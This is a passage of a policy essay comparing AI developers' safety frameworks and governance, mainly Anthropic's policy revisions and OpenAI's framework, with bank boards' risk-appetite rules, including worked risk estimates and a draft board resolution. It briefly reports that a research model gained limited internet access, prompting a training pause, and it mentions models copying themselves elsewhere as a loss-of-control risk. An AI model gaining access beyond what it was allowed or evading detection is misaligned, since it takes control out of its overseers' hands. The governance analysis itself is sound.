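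| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue that risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily to delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specific |

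The last row is the situation in Anthropic's collective-action argument, and probably the most likely one. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its two promises to delay apply only when there is clear or strong evidence about competitors. In the current version, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, a possibility it first spelled out in version 3.1.

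OpenAI's competitor clause, from April 2025, has the opposite default to Anthropic's. If OpenAI can't find out what a rival is doing, its safeguards stay where they are, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay if it can't find out. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

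OpenAI's clause is also weaker because it only requires OpenAI to keep a higher standard than the rival that released the dangerous model, so a very careless rival could in principle lower OpenAI's standard a long way. The requirement not to add meaningfully to overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but almost any other model adds little risk once a dangerous one is freely available. OpenAI's executives apply the clause through their normal procedure, whereas Anthropic needs votes from its board and its trust before marginal risk can play a major role.

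### Four more revisions in four months

Anthropic revised the policy again in April, May and July 2026. The most important edits concerned the threshold for automating AI research, which also defines a highly capable model.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed at which AI improves, or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies that the speed of AI improvement must double. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

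Version 3.1 gave two ways to reach the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observed or expected progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. The second also required that automated research plausibly accounted for much of the doubling and that the trend could plausibly lead to still faster progress.

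In version 3.4, of July, Anthropic added a comparison with the past. Let *g* be the current rate of progress, *g*₀ the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and *g*₁ the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The doubling tests are:

- version 3.1: *g* ≥ 2*g*₀
- version 3.4: *g* ≥ 2*g*₀ and *g* ≥ 2*g*₁

Suppose AI capabilities have continued to improve by 10 points a year, but other sources of progress have weakened, so that without AI's help the rate would now be only 4. Progress is 2.5 times what it would otherwise be, which passes the test in version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires 20 points a year, twice the company's actual rate.

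Anthropic gave this kind of case as its reason for the edit. The threshold is meant to detect AI accelerating its own improvement, and there is less reason to expect that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but AI accounts for 60% of the progress in the example, and a company that depends on AI that much may already find its own research hard to supervise. Version 3.4 also requires that even faster progress seem "likely", whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could" follow.

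Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, the evaluator that reviewed this part of the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic therefore made the threshold harder to meet at about the time it was getting close to it. The change may not have affected whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and the old definition was hard to apply, but a board should still question a change like this closely.

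Version 3.3, from May, made the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons easier to meet in one way and harder in another. Anthropic lowered the minimum harm from damage far beyond COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse. But a model now has to do the job of a scarce, world-leading specialist, whereas before it only had to help a team significantly. Anthropic compares against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold does not rise as competitors' models improve.

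The whole history looks like this:

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; no advance board approval of tests | New threshold for AI research; more internal review |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Nothing |
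| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause | Risk Reports, some outside review, votes on marginal risk |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing clear-cut: the AI research threshold uses a new comparison | Nothing clear-cut: Anthropic states that it may pause in other cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The trust approves outside reviewers and can ask for a review |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Weapons threshold requires a model to replace scarce experts | Weapons threshold counts less extreme harm |
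| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold harder to reach; fewer staff sure to see unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

Before version 3.4, Anthropic promised to share the unredacted reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises them a version with minimal redactions, and the full report to at least 200 people, because some of the information is too sensitive to spread widely in a growing company. This change may matter more than it seems, since employees were among the people most able to notice if a public report left out something important.

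Anthropic has been open about its policy revisions. It keeps old versions online, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report.

### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for automating AI research. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. In a document published the day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

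Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Relying on forecasts also makes sense, because an acceleration shows up in the data only after the research behind it has happened. An earlier version of the filing acknowledged that Anthropic had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards.

It is unclear which obligations now apply. Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. If no current model is highly capable, Anthropic can say that this duty does not yet apply. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead could apply sooner, because it covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

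The OCC expects banks to decide in writing, before a breach, how they will respond to one. Anthropic had spent five months refining the definition of its threshold, but when it met the threshold, it still had to work out what to do next.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause, so this is some evidence for its view that it can act cautiously without binding itself.

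But a voluntary pause is easier to end. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He has shown that he is willing. Under the policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally decide on a release alone, so the directors and trustees would be guaranteed a vote only if the case for resuming relied heavily on competitors' actions.

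### Did the board consent?

If Anthropic followed its rule that the board must approve changes, the board approved all eight revisions. The board's approval of the first version is on record, but Anthropic's change log does not name who approved later versions, so the main evidence for those is the rule itself. There is a little more evidence for version 3.0, because Semafor quotes a board member who defended the new, more flexible approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

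The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he asked to be released. Anthropic's board had the power to refuse to loosen the company's promise, but at least one director thought that loosening it was wise. The promise was dropped even though board ownership worked as designed.

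The board may still have had influence. A log of adopted changes leaves out proposals that directors rejected or executives decided not to make, just as inquiries into failed banks leave out the limits that held. Pressure from directors or trustees might have led to the trust's new powers in version 3.2. But there is no public example in the Anthropic case of the board refusing to weaken the safety framework, and a major promise was removed under a rule that required the board's consent.

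Executives could weaken some commitments without a vote. They can change the goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap as long as they share and publish the new version. They can also change how they test models and the details of their safeguards, as long as the safeguards stay equally strong. In April 2026, Anthropic replaced a goal of launching ambitious security research projects with more detailed goals for the projects it had launched. That change was an improvement, but executives could use the same procedure to weaken a goal. Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it could not reach it.

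### How OpenAI's revisions differ

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. In the new version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, choosing to handle it through other policies, and added the competitor clause.

Under the 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A board committee can ask for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. If the directors don't step in, management can revise the framework on its own.

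The difference between the power to approve a decision and the power to reverse it matters when directors are busy, badly informed or reluctant to start an argument. If the board does nothing, a change to Anthropic's framework fails, while a change to OpenAI's goes through. The directors of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse might have had grounds to overrule their executives, but some of the most important facts apparently never reached them.

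In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI planned another rewrite of its safety rules and was pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described stricter controls. Staff now prepare safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. The company reviews a model before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

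Executives should be free to add safeguards like these without waiting for the board, just as a bank's managers can keep its risk well below the level the board allows. But they should not be as free to remove them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 procedure, executives could drop the new reviews on their own authority, and the directors would have to notice and object to stop them.

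## How would an AI safety framework be written as a board's risk appetite statement?

The board would first set the yearly chance of catastrophe it is willing to accept, a figure that AI safety frameworks have lacked. The company would derive its capability thresholds and safeguard standards from that figure and compare its test results with them. The board would also have to approve the main assumptions behind the company's risk estimates. Otherwise, executives could bring a dangerous model within the limit by lowering an estimate.

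### Matching the parts

Each part of a bank's arrangement has a rough counterpart at an AI developer. The figures in the last column come from an invented example, explained below.

| At a bank | At an AI developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk capacity | A legal ceiling on danger to the public, which a regulator would have to set | None yet |
| Risk appetite | The tolerated probability of severe harm | At most 0.001 added catastrophes a year |
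| Risk limit | A capability threshold paired with a safeguard standard | For a model this capable, at most 1% of attempts at misuse may get past the safeguards |
| Risk profile | Test results for models and safeguards, turned into an estimate of risk | 0.005 added catastrophes a year |
| Limit breach | A model above the threshold without the required safeguards | 5% of attempts get past the safeguards |

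A bank's limit is usually a single ceiling, but an AI limit needs both a capability threshold and a standard for safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes this pairing in its report on frontier AI frameworks.

Existing frameworks contain little that would fill the appetite row. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No developer stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI and xAI set severity thresholds but gave no probability they would accept. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse was more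 than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

The limits were vague too. Many developers used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for the help a model gives an attacker, without saying how much help counted as meaningful. No developer committed to a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score of a hypothetical framework combining the best practice found at any developer on each criterion. It would get 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that developers can borrow governance from older industries, but that some of the methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, developers would find it easier to have a board vote on a number, as banks do, than to work out what that number should be.

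### Where the number would come from

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers state a risk tolerance, which would serve the same purpose as a bank's risk appetite. Ideally, this would be a maximum probability per year of a given amount of harm. If the harm is hard to quantify, a developer could describe a scenario in words and set a maximum probability for it. The paper's example is a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

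The developer would then choose key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a model may be, and key control indicators, which measure how well its safeguards work. Fixing any two of risk tolerance, capability and safeguards determines the third. In a fictional example from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. A developer that cannot reach that level must pause development until it can.

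To justify a figure such as 60% over 50% or 80%, Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to master before it raised, for example, a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would become the test. The researchers acknowledge that it is still difficult to link tasks to risk in this way.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is more cautious about basing decisions on such a number. A risk threshold directly limits what people care about, the likelihood and severity of harm, but estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Capability is easier to test, but it is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds,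 and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

They still see good reasons to write the number down. An executive who has to say in advance how much risk is too much cannot decide afterwards that whatever the tests found is acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit also helps a company divide its effort sensibly. Without one, it might spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while tolerating a much greater danger from biological weapons.

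Under one proposed option, a company that crossed a risk threshold would have to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto. A board could make this a little stricter by requiring the company to stop unless the directors allow it to continue. The decision would then not rest solely on an unreliable risk estimate, but executives could not ignore the estimate either.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often leave no safety margin between their thresholds and real danger, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one. There is also no agreed way to add up dangers as different as a pandemic, a cyberattack and discrimination, whereas a bank can total most of its risks because it can express them in money.

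The sum of a company's risk limits matters because its total tolerance can rise without any single limit rising. Koessler and colleagues cite US rocket launch rules, which used to set a separate threshold of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic release and blast. The rules now set one threshold of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. If an AI developer's board gave each newly discovered danger its own allowance, the total would grow each time.

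### A worked example

Suppose a developer is worried that terrorists will use its model to make a biological weapon. It estimates the danger like this:

added catastrophes per year = serious attempts per year × added chance of success × share of attempts that get past the safeguards

The added chance of success is how much the model's help improves a group's prospects, compared with the tools available in 2023. The company estimates 50 attempts, an added chance of 0.002 and a share of 0.05:

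50 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.005

The estimated risk is 0.005 added catastrophes a year, or one every 200 years on average. The board tolerates 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years, so the estimated risk is five times the board's limit.

The company could strengthen its safeguards until only 1% of attempts get past them:

50 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.001

Or an analyst could look again at the number of attempts and conclude that 10 is more realistic:

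10 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.001

Both calculations bring the company within its tolerance. In the second, the model, the safeguards and the terrorists are all the same as before.

The new estimate might be right, but it is hard to check, which also makes it easy for the company to change. The company has no good count of would-be bioterrorists, and Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold much of the relevant intelligence.

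Lowering all three figures slightly would be less conspicuous. If three teams each cut their estimate by 42%, the product falls by about 80%, to just under 0.001. Each team could see its cut as a modest correction, and the result could happen without anyone planning it.

Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest involving outside assessors, or splitting a risk into steps and asking different people about each one. That would stop a single analyst from skewing the estimate, but it would help less if all the assessors knew which estimate the company wanted.

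The board therefore has to approve the assumptions as well as the number. If it approves only the 0.001 figure, whoever estimates the number of attempts can change how much danger that figure allows. Silicon Valley Bank's managers did something similar when they assumed that deposits would stay longer.

The same formula gives the company its limits:

largest acceptable share = tolerance ÷ (attempts × added chance of success)

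With a tolerance of 0.001 and 50 attempts a year, the safeguard standards are:

| Added chance of success | Largest share of attempts that may get past the safeguards |
|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 100% |
| 0.002 | 1% |
| 0.004 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% |

The first row is the capability threshold, below which the model would be within the tolerance even without safeguards. If the company assumed 10 attempts instead of 50, the 1% standard would become 5%, and its existing safeguards would pass.

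### A draft resolution

A board could fit the essentials of its risk appetite statement on one page. In this draft, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 1,000 people, one of the UK National Risk Register's criteria for a catastrophic event.

1. The company's models together may add no more than 0.001 catastrophes a year through biological attacks. This is a ceiling, and the company will reduce the risk further wherever it can do so at reasonable cost.
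2. The company may train, use or release a model only if its safeguards meet the standard in the attached table for a model of that ability.
3. The attached list of assumptions is part of this resolution. It covers the number of serious attempts, the attackers' skills and resources, the comparison with the tools of 2023, and the methods for testing models and safeguards.
4. Executives may immediately adopt a change of assumption or method that raises the estimated risk. If a change would lower the estimate, the company will keep using the old one until the board has voted. The exception is when all such changes since the last vote lower the estimate by less than 10% in total.
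5. Only the board may exempt a model from a safeguard standard. An exemption must name the model, give reasons and end within 90 days.
6. A competitor's conduct does not change the tolerance, the table or the assumptions, but executives may cite it when they ask the board to change them.
7. The chief executive or the head of risk may add a safeguard or stop a model without asking the board.
8. The board will review this resolution every year, and before the company trains a model more capable than the table covers. If the board misses a review, the company may not release a more capable model until the review has taken place.

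Clause 4 is the most important and probably the most annoying to work with. Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance because the best tests changed too often. The 10% allowance lets staff make small corrections, and counting all the changes since the last vote stops them from lowering the estimate a little every month.

The directors would still leave the design of the tests to staff. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) says that international standards such as ISO 31000 make top management accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies accountable for overseeing how it does so. Approving a method and asking what it leaves out are part of oversight.

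The assumptions also need a rule for deciding which year an attack counts in. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month period would suit a company's planning, but that a group may take several years to develop a biological weapon. The board could count an attack in the year the attackers got help from the model, even if they might strike years later.

### Four attempts to weaken it

How would the resolution hold up if executives wanted to release a model that did not meet the standard? Under bank rules, they would need the board for some of the ways around it but not for others:

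| Attempted change | Who decides under typical bank rules | Who decides under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.005 | The board | The board |
| Replace the test of the safeguards with an easier one | Usually management, after independent staff have checked the method | The board, after the same check |
| Waive a safeguard for one model | Management, if it reduces risk elsewhere and the total stays within the appetite | The board |
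| Cite a competitor's release | The board if the tolerance changes, but perhaps management if only the method of measurement does | The board |

Raising the tolerance is perhaps the least likely of these changes because it is the most visible. Executives would have to ask the directors to accept five times as many deaths on average, and the minutes would record the directors' answer.

Switching to an easier test is a more tempting way to meet the standard. Suppose skilled testers used to spend a week trying to get past the safeguards and succeeded in 5% of attempts. Staff replace them with an automated attack that runs for an hour and succeeds in 1%. The estimated risk drops from 0.005 to 0.001, although the safeguards have not improved. Independent staff might reject the new test as too weak. If they accept it, perhaps because it is cheaper and more consistent, the company should restate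 its standard, as a bank should restate a limit. Because the same safeguards score one-fifth as high on the new test, a standard of 1% becomes 0.2%, and the model still fails.

The waiver is harder to judge because there may be a good reason for it. Suppose the safeguards block questions that vaccine researchers need to ask, and the company wants to give a vetted group of researchers a version without them. The company expects one serious attempt every four years from the group, which adds 0.25 × 0.002 × 1 = 0.0005 catastrophes a year. The public version, whose safeguards let 1% of attempts through, already uses up the whole tolerance. So the executives offer to improve those safeguards until only 0.5% get through, which would free exactly 0.0005.

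A bank's executives could often make this kind of trade between business lines themselves. *Open Problems* (Ziosi et al.) describes a similar principle in safety engineering, "globally at least equivalent", under which a reduction in one danger can make up for an increase in another. But the trade is sound only if the estimates on both sides are. The company can test whether its public safeguards improved, but its figure of one attempt every four years is little more than a guess. This uncertainty is a reason to leave the decision to the directors and to require them to review it after 90 days.

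Now suppose a competitor releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. The executives argue that terrorists will simply use that one, so the company should compare its model with the competitor's rather than with the tools of 2023. On that comparison, the added chance of success falls from 0.002 to, say, 0.0002:

50 × 0.0002 × 0.05 = 0.0005

The company's risk is now half its tolerance, with the same safeguards that failed before. But if all 50 groups use the competitor's model, the risk to the public is 50 × 0.002 × 1 = 0.1 catastrophes a year, a hundred times what the board would tolerate from its own company.

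The executives have a point, because holding back their own model would now prevent very little harm. The Frontier Model Forum adds that comparing risk against a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage, and may be impossible to sustain without industry-wide standards. But it warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, add up to a large danger. Koessler and colleagues worry that every company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all allow arguments like the executives'.

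Under the draft, the board could still agree with the executives, but only by voting to change the comparison. The directors could cite the bank principle that a firm should not base its limits strictly on those of its peers.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

A bank can check its estimates of loan losses against decades of defaults, but AI developers have no record of AI-assisted pandemics to check their estimates against. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative. Numerical estimates often come from experts' judgment.

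If each of the three figures in the example could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere between about 0.0002 and 0.135 catastrophes a year. The board's tolerance is within that range, so the estimate of 0.005 doesn't prove that the company is over it. A precise-looking number may also make directors more confident than they should be.

This is a good argument against applying the number automatically, but a weaker one against having a number. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders usually cannot tell what that level is. If the figures are written down, a director can at least ask why the company expects 10 attempts rather than 50.

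A change in risk is also easier to estimate than the level of risk. If better safeguards cut the share of successful attempts from 5% to 1%, the risk falls by 80%, whether there are 10 attempts a year or 500. A board can also leave a margin for error. To allow for an estimate that is three times too low, it could require the company to keep its estimate below 0.00033, which means letting through only 0.33% of attempts instead of 1%. Over time, developers could improve the estimates by collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

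Some dangers do not fit the formula. If people lose control of a model, for example, there may be no attackers to count. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind declined to set explicit criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned models because it considered its thresholds for such models exploratory.

Banks have a similar problem with reputational risk, which nobody can quantify. The Financial Stability Board says limits on such risks should still be measurable, if necessary through qualitative assessments. An AI developer's board could appoint five outside reviewers and require at least four to conclude that the company would detect a model copying itself to another computer in time to stop it. The reviewers could be wrong, but executives could not meet the standard just by calling the risk "moderate".

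### Whose risk is it?

The comparison with banks is weakest on who bears the losses. A bank sets its risk appetite against its own capital, so its shareholders take the first losses. An AI developer has no reserve that could absorb the losses from a pandemic. If a catastrophe cost $1 trillion, tolerating a 0.001 chance of one each year would impose an average cost of $1 billion a year, mostly on people who had no say.

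The directors may not know whether their tolerance is unusually high. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators' thresholds for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British regulator considered a yearly chance of one in 10,000 unacceptable and one in a million acceptable. The tolerance in the example is ten times the unacceptable level, for events at least as deadly. The benefits of AI might justify more risk than those of transporting chemicals, but the board would be deciding that for everyone else.

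Campos and colleagues and Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, the US regulator, rather than airlines or aircraft makers, sets the limit for catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, writes that the final decision on acceptable risk needs public debate and appropriate governance structures.

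A ceiling set by a regulator would fill the empty capacity row in the first table, and a board could then choose an appetite below it, as a bank's board does. Until then, a developer can consult the public, publish its number and explain any large difference from the risk that other industries accept. Board approval can make the number harder for executives to change, but it doesn't give the people who bear the risk a vote.

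### Fast progress and the word "appetite"

An annual review seems much too slow for AI. Suppose the added chance of success doubles every six months, from 0.002 in January to 0.008 a year later. A company whose safeguards let through 1% of attempts would go from exactly meeting its tolerance to four times its tolerance by the next review.

The tolerance itself would not need to change, however, because the table already requires better safeguards for a more capable model. The company would have to tighten its safeguards or stop, well before the board's next annual meeting on the subject. Testing has to keep up with the model's progress, and Campos and colleagues recommend scheduling tests both by time and by growth in the computing power used for training. The South Korean developer Naver's framework called for testing every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

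Directors can also do much of their work early. Campos and colleagues propose that, before the final training run, a company set its risk tolerance, model the risks and predict which safeguards it will need. The board would then not face these decisions for the first time in the week of a planned release.

A stated appetite may also encourage a company to take more risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* compares the tolerance to a budget that developers may "spend". A company with an estimated risk of 0.0004 could treat the remaining 0.0006 of its tolerance as room to remove inconvenient safeguards.

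Regulators in several industries deal with this by requiring even firms below the ceiling to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth. Clause 1 of the draft borrows this idea. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, cutting its annual probability from 0.001 to 0.0005 is worth $500 million a year, so a company already within its tolerance should still buy a $20 million safeguard that achieves this.

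Critics call this duty vague and say it can lead to harmful caution and stifle innovation. Executives and directors would disagree about what is reasonable. The board could keep the argument specific by asking at every review what the next safeguard would cost and how much risk it would remove.

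## Are AI developers' boards independent and informed enough?

The OCC asks large US banks to have at least two outside directors, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have more than that. But their directors may find it harder than a bank's to learn things that executives would rather not tell them. A bank's board controls the job and pay of the officer who measures the bank's risks, and its auditors answer to directors rather than to the chief executive. Neither developer has published an equivalent rule for the dangers of its models. At Meta, the directors' independence is also in doubt because the founder holds most of the votes.

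### What a bank's directors have to work with

Under the OCC's heightened standards, an independent director can't have worked for the bank or its parent in the previous three years, can't be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time, and must meet a stock exchange's test of independence. Two such directors on a board of twelve can't outvote the other ten, but they can ask awkward questions if they know enough to see what needs asking.

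The standards therefore give directors two sources of information that don't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. One is the head of independent risk management. The board controls this officer's appointment, removal and pay. The officer ranks just below the chief executive, and executives from the units that take the risks may not oversee the officer's department. The OCC expects the officer to tell directors about significant cases in which the chief executive ignores the bank's risk framework or lets others ignore it.

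The other source is internal audit. The board's audit committee approves the auditors' plans and the appointment, removal and pay of their head. The auditors must assess the risk framework every year and conclude whether it meets the OCC's standards. When they find a serious problem, they must identify its root cause and report whether the risk managers dealt with it in time. So the auditors also check the risk officer, who might be too close to the other executives or not know what is going on. Credit Suisse's chief risk officer recalled first hearing about Archegos two days before it defaulted.

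### Anthropic's trust and its founders

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic went public in November 2026, and suppliers such as Google and Broadcom were among the buyers of its shares. Under the structure it had disclosed in October, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

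The founders keep that vote even if they give away nearly all their other stock, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, the votes are divided in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

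The trust's power matters more to the safety framework than the founders' vote, because directors, rather than shareholders, must approve changes to the framework. If a director elected by the trust opposes the chief executive, the founders alone cannot vote that director out. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

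The trust's majority is also thin. Before the share sale, the board had seven seats, which the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed as follows:

| Who elects the director | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacant seat |
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
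| Preferred shareholders | Yasmin Razavi |

With every seat filled, the trust's directors could win a vote by four to three. One seat had been empty since May, so they could only tie, even though no rule had changed. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive normally broke ties. If the chief executive had proposed a weaker framework that month, and the trust's three directors had voted against it while the other three voted for it, the chief executive's casting vote would have passed it.

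Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board. Neither she nor the chief executive would count as independent under the OCC's test. Many banks also have an executive as chair, but a chair normally has a lot of influence over what the board discusses and for how long.

The trustees could partly make up for this by choosing directors willing to argue. They have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they rely on their choice of directors and on advice. Anthropic's filing describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October the four serving trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist who advises the government, and Ben Bernanke,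 who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis and saw what happens when boards don't know how much risk their firms are taking. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a bank's chief risk officer is its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this officer decides on releases with the chief executive, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and makes sure there are enough resources to carry it out.

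These duties are in tension. A bank's head of risk is supposed to challenge the people who want to take a risk, whereas Anthropic's officer helps to make the decision. The policy does not require the board to approve the officer's appointment, removal or pay, and it gives the officer no explicit right to bypass the chief executive and go straight to the directors. The officer may have such a right under an employment contract or in practice, but outsiders can't rely on it.

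In October 2024, Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, replacing another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Both are members of the company that holds the founders' special share. A co-founder has the standing to say no to a chief executive, which an ordinary risk manager may lack. But a bank could not put the head of its trading desk in charge of independent risk management, and a developer's head of research is in much the same position.

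If staff report that the officer has broken the policy, at least one director must receive the report. Anthropic also promises to tell the board promptly about any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. This helps when somebody has broken a rule, but less when the officer has interpreted a vague rule generously, because there may be no violation to report.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

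A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that develops and sells OpenAI's models. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object if it met certain conditions. The main documents are the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

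The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. Those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases models. The committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Executives therefore can't get a model past the committee simply by raising a threshold or choosing an easier test. This is an advantage over a board that votes only on the text of a framework.

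The California Attorney General also secured for the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right might cover changes to OpenAI's safety framework. Under the April 2025 version, such changes take effect unless the directors intervene. But the memorandum does not mention changes to the framework, and the details of the right are in a separate contract between the foundation and the company.

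Most of the company's directors must be independent, though the company's board judges who qualifies. The foundation's board is less independent of the company, because only two of its directors, one of them the chair of the safety committee, have to stay off the company's board. If all the others sit on both boards, the foundation's power to remove the company's directors is held largely by those same directors. Sharing directors does keep the foundation informed. The committee's chair can also attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information the company's directors regularly get.

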